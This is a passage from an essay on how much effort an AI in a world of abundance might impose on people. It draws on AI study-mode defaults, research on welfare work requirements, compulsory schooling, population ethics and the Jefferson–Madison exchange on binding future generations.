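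Anthropic had launched a similar Learning Mode for Claude that April, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*. Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. At first, users had to select both modes themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published how many people use these modes, so outsiders can't tell how many learners would keep them if they were the default.

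OpenAI made study mode optional even for children. In August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, in which it automatically enrols users it believes are under 18, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. When the system detects that a teenager is trying to make it do their homework, it suggests study mode, but the teenager can ignore the suggestion.

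Since July 2026, parents have been able to make a teenager's new ChatGPT chats start in study mode, with exceptions such as chats inside projects. The parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts. The teenager can't change the setting while the accounts are linked but can unlink them at any time, and ChatGPT then notifies the parent. This gives some authority to parents who use the setting, but OpenAI still chooses the default for teenagers whose parents never open the menu.

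OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the other defaults. Safeguards against sensitive content and permission to use teenagers' conversations to improve OpenAI's models are both on. Scheduled study hours, and quiet hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT at all, are off. The safeguards protect teenagers, while the use of their conversations mainly benefits the company. Leaving study mode off is harder to interpret, because teenagers use ChatGPT for much besides homework, including simple questions that don't call for tutoring, such as when a shop closes.

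Today a company like OpenAI usually sets the default, and companies benefit when people use their products. This can favour guided lessons over easy answers, since a lesson can keep a student in conversation for longer. But Sunstein and Thaler point out that a cafeteria with competitors will not do well by serving healthy food that tastes terrible. In the same way, a company that started everyone on hints would risk losing users to a rival that gave answers. It might choose full help even if its staff believed that most learners would be better off with less. Competition pushes companies to give people what they want at the moment they ask, when present bias is strongest.

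### Other ways to choose the starting point

The AI could refuse to start until the user has chosen a level of help. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied forced choice in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), again using retirement savings. When a company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its plan, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. Carroll and colleagues concluded that forced choice works best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate. Both conditions seem to hold for difficulty.

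Forced choice lets individuals decide, including the 50 who would otherwise have kept the default. Sunstein and Thaler object that forcing a choice is itself paternalistic towards people who would rather not choose. The company also keeps some influence, because it writes the question and decides when to ask it. "Do you want to learn this?" and "Shall I hold back the answer?" could describe the same setting and get different replies. The cellist would choose hints if asked a week before he practises, but full help if asked on the evening itself. A single question can't cover his music, his cooking and his letters, but if he were asked before every task, he would soon click any answer to dismiss the question.

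A personal default spares the cellist the questions by having the AI guess how much help he wants. Suppose that half of the 50 people who never switch would want full help if they thought about it, and half would want less. Any single default suits 25 of them, while an AI that guesses correctly four times in five would suit 40. But guessing gives power to the AI and to the company that holds the data. Because these people rarely change settings, most of the ten given the wrong setting will keep it, and few complaints will reveal the mistakes. Claude already makes similar guesses when it judges whether a user would endorse relying on it. If an AI told the cellist, "I'm starting with a hint because you said you wanted to learn", he could at least correct its guess easily.

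Public bodies can set defaults too. The American SECURE 2.0 Act requires most new retirement plans of the type Choi and colleagues studied to enrol employees automatically and raise their savings rates unless they opt out. A legislature could similarly require every AI to start with hints when a child asks about schoolwork. This would give power to voters and to officials, who are easier to hold to account than a company. It would also let companies start with hints without losing users to rivals that didn't, much as a helmet rule let hockey players wear helmets without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

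The critic in Cato Unbound fears that rules that set defaults will gradually become stricter. Banning smoking on aeroplanes once looked like a reasonable compromise, but it came to seem mild once cities began banning smoking in bars. A rule that lets people opt out might likewise lead to one that doesn't. That is a reason to protect the right to opt out in the same law, but a weak reason to let companies set the default, since they can also remove the option whenever they like.

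A delay before full help would keep every option open. The AI might give a hint at once and the answer ten minutes later to anyone who still wanted it. Time to think may also weaken the default's influence. In experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), defaults had a larger effect on people who had to decide quickly, and little or none on people who had longer. But those people were taking time over a choice, which is different from waiting impatiently for an answer.

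A wait also makes help less tempting. In the earlier example of present bias, the cellist took help on the day because it felt like 0, while practising unaided felt like −1. If waiting for help felt like −1.5, he would practise as planned. For a man who cares less about playing well, the same practice might be worth 4 next month instead of 10. It still takes 6 of effort, so even a week ahead he would not plan to do it. On the day, practising feels like 0.5 × 4 − 6 = −4, so he would rather wait for the help. A short delay therefore keeps the cellist to his plan without making the other man practise, though the other man does have to wait.

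The user still makes the final decision, but whoever sets the length of the delay also has power over him. If the delay were long enough to make waiting feel worse than −4, the second man would practise too, although he had never wanted to.

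## Work requirements: what happened when effort was imposed for people's own good

Governments already make some aid depend on work, job search, training or other set activity. Defenders of these work requirements often say that they benefit the people who have to meet them. Researchers have studied the results for decades, so there is an unusually long record of what happens when governments impose effort on adults partly for their own good.

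### The case for obligation

The American political scientist Lawrence Mead made the best-known case for work requirements. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), he argued that American welfare programmes had failed more because they asked for nothing in return than because they gave too much. He thinks most poor adults already believe they should work. *Working for a Living* (1992), Reason's review of one of his later books, quotes his view that "nonwork occurs simply because work is not enforced". In his account, many long-term recipients no longer believe that effort will get them anywhere, so new opportunities alone do not lead them to work.

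In an essay for the Australian Institute of Family Studies, Mead criticises both liberals and conservatives for the "competence assumption", the belief that poor adults can advance their own interests. He thinks many of them also need direction. In *The New Paternalism*, Mead (1997) examines programmes that supervise poor people in return for supporting them, and writes that "those who would be free must first be bound". Suppose a caseworker expects a mother at work on Monday, helps her find child care, and telephones if she doesn't arrive. In Mead's view, this gives her week a structure she wants but can't create alone.

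The mother is then in much the same position as the cellist, who plans to practise but gives up on the day. Mead appeals to values he believes she already holds. But unlike Odysseus, who asked his men to tie him to the mast, she didn't ask for the caseworker. Unless she agrees, Mead is relying on hypothetical consent.

Mead also defends work requirements as a matter of reciprocity. Mead (2013), in *Making Welfare Work*, told Congress that under the 1990s reforms society would help needy families, but in return the adults "must work alongside the taxpayers". Other supporters want to spend less. They expect the new work requirement for Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people on low incomes, to save $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026).

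Reciprocity and saving money would no longer justify work requirements in Bostrom's solved world. If AI produced everything, no taxpayer would be working to support anybody, and cutting someone's aid would save nothing that mattered. But work might still be good for the person who does it, so to judge whether an AI should require effort, we need to know whether work requirements made recipients' lives better. Most studies have instead measured whether recipients found jobs and stopped claiming benefits.

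### The experiments of the 1990s

The strongest evidence comes from American experiments that began in the early 1990s and tested eleven mandatory programmes in seven places. Researchers randomly assigned single parents on welfare to a programme or to a control group that faced no requirement. They followed more than 40,000 families for five years in the largest study of its kind, according to MDRC's *Moving People from Welfare to Work*. Some programmes pushed parents to take a job quickly, and others sent them to classes first. A parent who refused to take part could lose some of the family's cash aid.

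Hamilton, Freedman and colleagues (2001) found in *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* that nearly all the programmes they studied raised employment and earnings, although the gains had mostly shrunk by the fifth year. The most successful programme, in Portland, Oregon, raised average earnings by about a quarter over the five years. It encouraged parents to hold out for a good job and let some of them train briefly first.

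Most parents in the control groups also worked at some point. In most of the programmes, parents lost about as much in welfare and food aid as they gained in wages, so their total income hardly changed. The programmes had few effects on their children, good or bad. People who care about reciprocity can call this a success because parents earned more of what they lived on. To call it a success, a paternalist also has to claim that the same income is better for a person who has earned it, which may be true, but we can't test it with earnings records.

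In the experiments, programmes that barely enforced participation tended to achieve the least. Among those that did enforce it, cutting aid to more people did not reliably bring larger gains. A credible expectation that parents would take part, backed by someone who noticed when they didn't, may have mattered more than the penalties themselves.

Minnesota tested a more generous programme from 1994. Parents who worked could keep more of their welfare, and long-term recipients had to work or prepare for work. Another group got the extra money without the requirement, which let researchers separate the two effects. The money alone raised incomes, and adding the requirement moved more parents into full-time jobs. Children of long-term recipients behaved better and did better at school, but most of this improvement also appeared in families that faced no requirement.

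Supporters can point to a larger success outside these experiments, the 1996 federal law that attached work requirements and time limits to cash aid nationwide. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, had predicted that the law would push 1.1 million more children into poverty. Instead, child poverty fell for several years, the number of families on welfare dropped by more than half, and many more single mothers took jobs. Mead (2005) says in *Research and Welfare Reform* that many academics' predictions proved incorrect, and he is right about the first few years. But the economy was also growing fast, and Congress had recently raised tax credits for low-paid parents, so the requirements account for only part of these changes.

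### Health insurance and food aid

More recent requirements have done less for employment. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid. People aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities, or show that they were exempt. For *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Sommers, Goldman and colleagues surveyed 5,955 people on low incomes by telephone in Arkansas and three comparison states. Between 2016 and 2018, the share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without health insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, but employment did not rise.

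More than 95 per cent of the people targeted by the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. Yet nearly one in four of those subject to it lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Out of 100 people, that would mean at most five failed the requirement but about 24 lost their insurance. Even if all five were among the 24, the other 19 had met the requirement or should have been exempt. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sources, but no plausible correction would show that most of the people who lost coverage had failed the requirement.

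Arkansas therefore shows that a badly run requirement can hurt people who are already doing what it demands. It is much weaker evidence about whether work would benefit idle people, because the rule covered so few of them. Supporters could also object that the rule lasted only nine months. Sommers, Chen and colleagues followed up in late 2019 and still found no gain in employment after eighteen months (*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*), but the court had suspended the rule by then.

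Food aid provides a better test of how work requirements affect people who weren't working. Under a long-standing federal rule, adults under 50 without children or disabilities could get food stamps for only three months in three years unless they worked or trained about 20 hours a week. In *Employed in a SNAP?*, Gray, Leive and colleagues (2023) used linked records of aid and earnings to compare people in Virginia just below and just above the age cutoff. People aged 49 and 50 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the rule.

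Gray and colleagues found that the work requirement raised the share of existing food aid recipients who left the programme by 23 percentage points, or 64 per cent, which implies a rise from about 36 to 59 per cent. It cut overall participation among the adults it covered by 53 per cent, and homeless people were especially likely to lose aid. The study found no effect on employment. Some of its estimates suggested higher earnings, so a few people may have worked more, but many more lost their food aid.

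*SNAP and Employment*, a review from the conservative research institute AEI, warns against broad conclusions about whether work requirements lead people to work more. It finds more consistent evidence that they reduce participation in SNAP.

### Whether people were glad of it

Mead's argument predicts that having a job can make people happier even if they earn no more, and two studies give this some support. In 2011 the economist John Ifcher compared answers to a long-running American survey before and after the reforms of the 1990s, and concluded that single mothers had become happier relative to comparison groups. Chris Herbst reached a similar conclusion from a different survey two years later. Tax credits and wages were also rising during this period, so neither could isolate the effect of the work requirements. But their results count against the claim that pushing mothers into work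 made them miserable.

The Welfare Conditionality project, which ran in Britain from 2013 to 2018, gave a much more negative account. Peter Dwyer and colleagues interviewed 481 people whose benefits or services came with conditions, up to three times each over two years. They concluded that the conditions did little to get people into work and keep them there. Sanctions, meaning cuts for breaking the conditions, led to debt, worse health and in some cases crime committed to get by. A minority said the pressure had helped, usually when it came with real support. The interviews show in detail how sanctions affected people's lives, but the project had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have found work without the conditions.

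Few researchers have asked people whether they endorse the obligation to work. In 1993 Thomas Brock and colleagues reviewed American programmes that required welfare recipients to work unpaid for their benefits. Most participants thought the requirement was fair, but most also thought the agency they worked for benefited more than they did, and they would have preferred a paid job. This is some evidence for Mead's belief that recipients share the norm he wants to enforce. It is weaker evidence that they wanted it enforced on them, since people can think a tax is fair and still hope to avoid paying it.

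Their approval might also reflect effort justification, people's tendency to value what they have suffered for. No study seems to have asked people ten years later whether they were glad of the requirement and compared them with similar people who never faced one. Anyone who wants an AI to impose effort for people's own good would need that comparison more than employment figures.

### Mistakes an AI might not make

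Some of the harm came from paperwork. In Arkansas, many people had never heard of the work requirement or didn't know how to report their hours. If an AI system had access to records showing that a woman worked 100 hours last month, she wouldn't need to file a form, so past work requirements may have done more harm than similar ones run by AI would.

The United States is about to test how much better administration can help. In July 2025 Congress imposed a work requirement on adults who get Medicaid through the expansion that most states have adopted. The federal rule, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), requires states to start by 1 January 2027. According to Salcedo's *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* (2026), the requirement will apply to people aged 19 to 64 in 43 states and Washington, D.C. They must complete 80 hours a month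 of work, volunteering or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month. Parents of children aged 13 or under and people who are pregnant, disabled or medically frail are among those exempt.

The government has offered states a reprieve until July from removing people from Medicaid, and they have until 11 December to decide whether to use it, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). They must still check who complies with the work requirements in the meantime. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

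Nebraska began its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people there had lost coverage or been unable to get it by the end of September. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had failed to provide information the state asked for. The center attributes these losses to red tape. That is probably true of many, but a person who isn't working also has little reason to return the form, so the figure doesn't show how many met the requirement.

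Nebraska tries to spare people the form. According to Michigan Public (2026), it can confirm from its own records that about three-quarters of the people subject to the rule comply. An AI with access to everyone's payslips, timetables and medical notes could probably confirm compliance for nearly all of them. But this would require constant observation of how people spend their days, and someone who resents having to prove that he works might resent that more.

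Better information would not settle every case either. Even if an AI had every detail of a person's illness, somebody would still have to decide how severe it must be to excuse them from the work requirement. Congress exempted people who are medically frail, and the government then added a test of whether their condition significantly limited their ability to meet the requirement. Salcedo reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down that test in October.

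Georgia's experience shows how a work requirement can keep people from applying at all. Since 2023 the state has offered Medicaid to some poor adults on condition that they work. Officials expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but only about 8,000 signed up in the first two years, KFF Health News reports. By August 2026 the programme covered about 18,500 people (Hart, 2026, *Would Gov. Brian Kemp really shut down his Pathways Medicaid program?*). *Georgia Helped Inspire the Medicaid Work Rules* (Lumpkins and Whitehead, 2026) explains that the programme's rules could expire just as the federal ones they helped inspire take effect. The governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants full expansion, which would raise the income limit from 100 to 138 per cent of the poverty line but bring in the federal work requirement.

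An AI could make a work requirement less cruel by removing most of the administrative mistakes, but good administration can't make the requirement benefit people, which is the justification for having one. The experiments of the 1990s were far better run than the Arkansas rule, and they left most families with about the same income.

### Rules for other people

The people who write work requirements seldom have to meet them. PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* reports that one official defended the Medicaid rule by saying that recipients who stay at home spend 6.1 hours a day "watching television or just hanging around". KFF, a health research organisation, objected that the figure may not accurately describe how disabled recipients who don't work spend their time. Even if the figure is correct, six hours of television a day would be just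 as bad for someone living on inherited money, and nobody proposes to make that person work to keep their health insurance.

Mead could reply that the government has leverage only over people it supports, and that an idle heir costs the public nothing. Both points may be true, but they concern reciprocity and expense. If the reason for a rule is that idleness harms the idle person, the heir needs the rule as much as anyone. Lawmakers leave him alone, which suggests that recipients' own good is not their main concern, or that they would find such concern insulting if it were directed at them.

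Exempting rule-makers from their own requirements also keeps them ignorant of the problems people face in complying. Arkansas officials would soon have learned what was wrong with the state's website if they had been required to use it to report their own hours each month.

An AI would be more thoroughly exempt, since it has no evenings to fill and no skills to lose from disuse. The people who run it might be exempt too, if they kept a version for themselves that did whatever they asked. Whoever sets a level of difficulty should have to live at that level, with no way to buy an exception. A town that bans implants for all its residents at least meets that standard, because those who vote for the ban will have to practise as well. This would not make the level fair to everyone, since a councillor who loves hard work would hardly notice a rule that made her neighbour miserable.

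### Food and medicine as the penalty

Work requirements usually threaten to take away something people can't do without. In their follow-up, Sommers and colleagues found that among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the past year, half had serious trouble paying medical debts, 56 per cent had delayed care because of its cost and 64 per cent had delayed taking medicines. These harms were a heavy penalty for missing out on whatever benefit work might have brought them.

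In November 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that let job centres cut a claimant's basic benefit by 30 per cent for refusing suitable work or training, by 60 per cent for a second refusal within a year, and entirely after that. The court held that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living, and that people don't lose their dignity by behaving badly. It still allowed the state to require claimants to help end their own need, and to cut benefits by 30 per cent if claimants could avoid the cut by cooperating and hardship cases were exempt. It rejected larger cuts because the state had not shown that they worked well enough to justify such a burden.

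The judges did not accept building a person's character as a reason for the duty to work. They called that kind of paternalism foreign to the German constitution. They accepted only one reason, that claimants should stop needing public support, and abundance would remove that reason.

German politicians have since loosened benefit sanctions and then tightened them again. From 2023 a new benefit limited most cuts to between 10 and 30 per cent. In 2024 parliament again let job centres withhold the whole standard allowance, though not housing costs, for up to two months from people who persistently refused an actual job. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a stricter bill, planned to take effect during 2026, that would completely withdraw benefits from people who refuse work or repeatedly miss appointments.

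An AI could give the cellist food, housing and medical care whatever he did, and refuse only to implant the skill. If he didn't practise, he wouldn't be able to play Bach, but that would hardly be a punishment. Because nobody's food or medicine would be at risk, the worst findings about sanctions don't carry over.

It also limits what the AI could achieve. Refusing a man an implant gives him a reason to practise only if he wants to play. To get effort from someone who wants nothing that effort would bring, the AI would have to threaten something he does want, as an ordinary work requirement does.

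### A year of school that nobody asked for

Most people readily accept compulsory schooling as a form of imposed effort, though it keeps many children in school after they would rather have left. In *Do dropouts drop out too soon?* (2007), the economist Philip Oreopoulos studied what happened when Britain, Canada and the United States raised the school-leaving age. He compared pupils born slightly too late to leave under the old rule, who had to stay on, with those born slightly earlier. He estimated that an extra compulsory year raised lifetime wealth by about 15 per cent. Those who had to stay were also less likely to be unemployed, in poor health or unhappy as adults.

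Oreopoulos thought that pupils who leave school early probably ignore the future or give it too little weight. Some later agree that they chose badly. John Bridgeland and colleagues surveyed 467 young Americans who had left high school without finishing, and 74 per cent said they would stay if they could choose again. Hindsight may have made staying look easier than it was, but they knew from experience what leaving was like.

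Later researchers found smaller benefits. Paul Devereux and Robert Hart (2010), using larger British earnings surveys, put the return at 4 to 7 per cent for men and zero for women. Melvin Stephens and Dou-Yan Yang (2014) showed that many of the American gains disappeared once they allowed for regions improving at different speeds. Damon Clark and Heather Royer (2013) found that two British reforms had little effect on health. So even for schooling, where public support for compulsion is strongest, researchers disagree about how much good the last compulsory year does.

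Such estimates aren't the main reason people accept compulsory schooling. Adults already make most decisions for children, the rule covers rich and poor, and nearly everyone who votes for it has been through it. Truants don't normally lose food or medical care. School therefore avoids several of the faults of work requirements, which suggests that people object less to compulsory effort than to who has to make it and what happens if they refuse.

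But much of the measured benefit of compulsory schooling is higher pay, which would not matter in a solved world. Schools would still teach children to read and to judge things for themselves, but the case for keeping a reluctant sixteen-year-old in a mathematics class would have to rest on what he gained from the mathematics besides earning power.

### Work that nobody needs done

Defenders of work requirements often say that work gives people self-respect. Nebraska's governor hoped recipients would learn that their contributions to the state "make a difference" (ABC News, 2026). Making a difference is a good reason to want a job in a hospital kitchen, because patients need lunch. In a solved world, an AI would make the lunch, and any work the state required would only keep people occupied.

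The philosopher Jon Elster explained why such work might fail in *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?* (1988). He accepts that a job can support a person's self-respect, but he thinks it does so as a by-product of making or doing something that other people value. If a government creates jobs to give people self-respect, and the workers know it, they also know that nobody wanted what they produce, which undermines the self-respect the jobs were meant to provide. A man can be proud of digging a ditch that drains a field, but not in the same way if an official has it filled in every night and tells him the digging is for his benefit.

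An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh makes this look a little too pessimistic. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One group did simple paid work recording what people around them were doing, another got the same money without working, and a control group got only a small payment. The work improved mental wellbeing considerably more than the money alone. When asked to continue for a time without pay, two-thirds of the workers agreed.

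The refugees' task was hardly essential to the camp, but the researchers did want the records. The refugees also had almost nothing else to do and could turn the job down. The experiment is good evidence that people can value work for more than its wages, but not that they would value a task they had to accept, or one that an AI invented for them and could do better itself.

The AI could hide that the task was useless, but Yudkowsky rejects that kind of bluff, and the AI would have to maintain it for as long as anyone worked.

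Elster's argument does not apply to the cellist's scales, because the cellist practises to play, not to gain self-respect. Any self-respect he gains comes from playing well. The argument also does not rule out every benefit of pointless work. Required hours of work might give a lonely man company and a reason to get dressed in the morning, even if he knew the work was useless. But a choir would give him both without anyone forcing him to join.

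## People born after the level has been fixed

The refugees who recorded life in their camp could turn the job down, and the lonely man could stay away from the choir. The cellist could at least argue with his neighbours before they voted to ban skill implants. Someone born in the town a century later will grow up under the ban without having had a chance to refuse it or argue against it before the vote.

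A girl born after the level of difficulty is fixed can't consent to it, and it is hard to say even what she would have consented to. An AI that works out what the cellist would want on reflection starts from his existing character, including his impatience and his love of Bach, but a girl who doesn't exist yet has no character to start from. What she comes to want will depend partly on whether she grew up practising, so the AI would have to set the level before it could find out what she thought of it. Yudkowsky's proposed plan begins with the billions of people alive when the AI starts, and people born later would at first count only because the people already alive cared about them.

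### Why nobody seems to be worse off

The choice also affects who is born. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a version in which the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries and much lower after that.

Difficulty could follow the same pattern. Suppose a country chooses between Ease, where AI does nearly everything, and Effort, where AI leaves people much to do. For two hundred years, life is slightly more pleasant under Ease than under Effort. By then people under Ease have lost their skills, their orchestras and much of their interest in one another, and life becomes dull, though still worth living.

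Ida is born into this dull period. She seems to have a complaint against the people who chose Ease, but it is hard to say what it is. Under Effort, her ancestors would have spent their evenings in different places and met different people. Even couples who met anyway would have conceived at different moments, from different sperm and egg cells, so they would have had different children. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive under Ease would also have existed under Effort. If the country had chosen Effort, Ida would almost certainly never have existed, so Ease did not make her worse off.

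Many people believe that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If they are right, and if nobody else suffered, choosing Ease was not wrong. By the same reasoning, the founders would have done nothing wrong by choosing Effort, even if they had chosen carelessly and it had produced generations of exhausted people.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts such conclusions. He thinks they seem wrong because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made a person worse off, and we forget that these cases are unusual. But people who understand the difference still tend to think using up the resources was wrong.

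Part of the puzzle disappears if somebody is still enforcing the level. A twenty-year-old man living under Effort can't say that his great-great-grandparents made him worse off by banning implants. But he can say that the AI makes him worse off by refusing him one today, because he now exists whatever anyone does next. Ida can say much the same if her neighbours could reopen the music school and won't. It would be odd if the founders could escape this kind of complaint simply by making their choice permanent, so that nobody was left to answer it.

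### Complaints that need no comparison

Joel Feinberg compared people who bring a burdened child into existence with a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out. The man is better off on balance, so he has no claim against the rescuer. Seana Shiffrin rejects the comparison. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes her example, in which a man called Wealthy can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon, and one of them breaks Unlucky's arm. The gold may be worth more to Unlucky than an unbroken arm, but he still seems entitled to damages.

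Shiffrin's explanation is that people may generally cause someone a small harm without their consent to prevent a greater one, but not merely to provide a benefit. The rescuer saved a life, whereas Wealthy only made Unlucky richer. Someone who doesn't exist yet is in no danger, so creating her can't save her from a greater harm.

This rule counts more heavily against Effort than against Ease. People who leave dangerous winters in the world so that their descendants can be proud of surviving them expose those descendants to harm for the sake of a benefit, as they would by dropping gold bricks on them. The rule less clearly condemns cello practice. For Shiffrin, harm involves a serious conflict between a person's will and their circumstances, which a child who has to practise for years may or may not experience. Elizabeth Harman instead lists bad states such as pain, disease and death. By her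 standard, withholding a cure from later people harms them, but leaving them to practise scales mostly doesn't.

Shiffrin's rule applies to nearly all parents, since every life contains burdens the child never agreed to. She accepts this and thinks it helps explain why parents owe their children support. But many people will be more confident that ordinary parents do nothing wrong than that her premises are true.

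Another reply is that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone. On impersonal principles, a world can be worse because its people live worse lives than other people would have lived. Suppose Ease would produce 12 billion people with a wellbeing of 70 each, and Effort would produce 10 billion with a wellbeing of 80 each.

| | People | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
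| **Ease** | 12 billion | 70 | 840 billion |
| **Effort** | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |

Ease has the higher total wellbeing and Effort the higher average, so the two most familiar impersonal principles disagree about which is better. Both principles also have awkward implications in other cases. If only the total matters, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. If only the average matters, adding a very happy child makes the world worse whenever everyone else is even happier. Parfit considered a narrower principle that avoids both problems. It holds that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. But this principle probably doesn't apply here, because the two policies would probably lead to different numbers of births.

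An impersonal principle can explain why Ida's dull life matters even though nobody made her worse off. But it relies on the figures 70 and 80, which assume an answer to the disputed question of how good an easy life is compared with a demanding one. Even correct figures would show only which world was better, not that the founders were entitled to choose it for her.

### People who approve of how they grew up

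The people who fix the level might hope that later people will settle the matter by approving of their choice. Parfit suggested that if someone will never regret a choice, we might treat them as having waived any right it violated, much as we assume that an unconscious patient agrees to urgent surgery. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman thinks a child can be glad to be born without giving up "his birthright", which includes being born into good enough circumstances.

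Approval is especially weak evidence when the level of difficulty has shaped the person who approves. Someone who grew up under Ease may think it cruel to make children practise, and someone who grew up under Effort may think Ease degrading. Both may be sincere and have good arguments. The cellist's friends could compare what he wanted before the implant with what he wanted afterwards, but Ida had no opinion before her upbringing began. We also can't ask how she would have felt under Effort, because she would not have existed.

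Descendants' contentment with a life without work would be poor evidence that the founders chose well, and the founders' own reactions are no more reliable. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks that even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects something about a good future to horrify us too. If he is right, our disgust at a life without work is poor evidence against it.

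People who have lived at both levels of difficulty could judge better than people who have known only one, though those who move are probably the ones who were unhappy at home, which may bias their judgment. There would be such people only if places with different levels existed and let people move between them, so a single level for the whole world would remove the best evidence about whether that level was right.

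### Choosing for children

Children are the closest existing case, because adults already decide how much difficulty they face. Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, when state law required attendance until 16. The fathers wanted the children to spend those years working on the farm and at home. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, accepted that Amish children "must learn to enjoy physical labor" and that high school would get in the way.

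Burger's reasons would give less support to a town that kept implants from its children than to the Amish. He argued that anyone who left the Amish would still find work, because employers value hard workers, but nobody in a solved world needs to find work. He also protected the Amish because their reasons were religious. Rejecting modern life on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have qualified, and a town that keeps implants from children because it thinks practice is good for people has a reason more like Thoreau's.

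Justice Byron White joined the decision but found it close. He pointed out that some of these children might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that the state had a legitimate interest in giving them an option besides the life they knew. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with leaving school. He thought the court should hear from the other two before it let their fathers decide, since the children's future was at stake. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents and that the children were not parties to the case.

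A court can ask a fifteen-year-old what she wants, as Douglas argued. But Frieda's upbringing had already shaped much of her outlook by that age, and nobody can usefully ask a two-year-old which kind of childhood she would prefer.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argues that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the right to do so in advance by making the choice impossible. They should therefore keep as many options open as they reasonably can until the child is able to choose. By the same reasoning, a young adult should be able to live with a lot of help or with little. Someone who has learned to concentrate and put up with failure can accept an AI's help at any age, but a demanding life may be out of reach for someone who never had to do either. Feinberg's principle supports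 asking children to make some effort even where adults may do as they like.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open. A child who tries everything may not master anything, and fine violinists usually begin years before they can judge whether the effort is worth it. Implants would reopen some of these options by letting adults acquire skills later, but they could not provide a childhood spent learning those skills, so parents would still have to decide which options mattered.

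Infants are an even harder case for anyone who wants each person to decide, because an AI that served only a baby's own volition might never let it grow into an adult. Producing such "super-infants" looks to Yudkowsky like following a philosophy "off a cliff", though he allows that people in the thirty-second century might ask who we are to judge. He also mentions a rule that would make every six-year-old grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. Most people would accept this rule. It would impose twelve years of growing up on children who had not asked for it, but leaving them as they are would also mean choosing for them.

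### Whether the living may bind their successors

Parents' authority normally ends when their children grow up, and in September 1789 Thomas Jefferson asked whether a generation's authority ends too. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He reasoned that a majority binds everyone else only while it is a majority, so constitutions, laws and public debts should all expire after that time. He did not think a power to repeal them was enough, because determined minorities can block a repeal.

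Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but would not work. A constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age. Each expiry would encourage factions, and the country might have no government if people failed to agree on a new one in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and uncertainty would discourage the "steady exertions of industry" that permanent laws produce.

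This last objection is a particular problem for people who want to preserve difficulty. A twelve-year-old girl might not begin ten years of practice if the ban on implants could expire when she is fifteen. The case for fixed rules was that people could plan their lives around them, and an expiry date makes that harder.

Madison also thought that one generation could fairly leave obligations to the next. The living benefit from what the dead built, and borrowing to resist an invasion also protects people not yet born. He required only that the burdens not exceed the benefits. But a generation could pass this test while leaving its successors a mistaken ban on implants, if it also left them a cure for ageing. The cure is worth so much that it would easily outweigh the ban, even though the generation could have left the cure without the ban.

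Madison argued that people born into a society must obey its laws because they tacitly assent to them, and he inferred this assent wherever nobody objected. Otherwise, every law would need fresh approval each time someone came of age. The inference is reasonable when objecting can change something, but if no one can alter the level of difficulty, people may keep quiet because objecting is pointless. Madison would have been pleased to see the country keep Jefferson's principle in view as a "salutary curb" on unnecessary burdens, but he had little hope that it would.

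Jefferson's figure of nineteen years also depends on people dying. Suppose an AI has ended ageing, and a town of 1,000 adults gains ten more each year as its children grow up. If nobody leaves or dies, the original 1,000 adults will still make up 84 per cent of the 1,190 voters after nineteen years. The newcomers will take a century to match them in number.

### A choice that could last indefinitely

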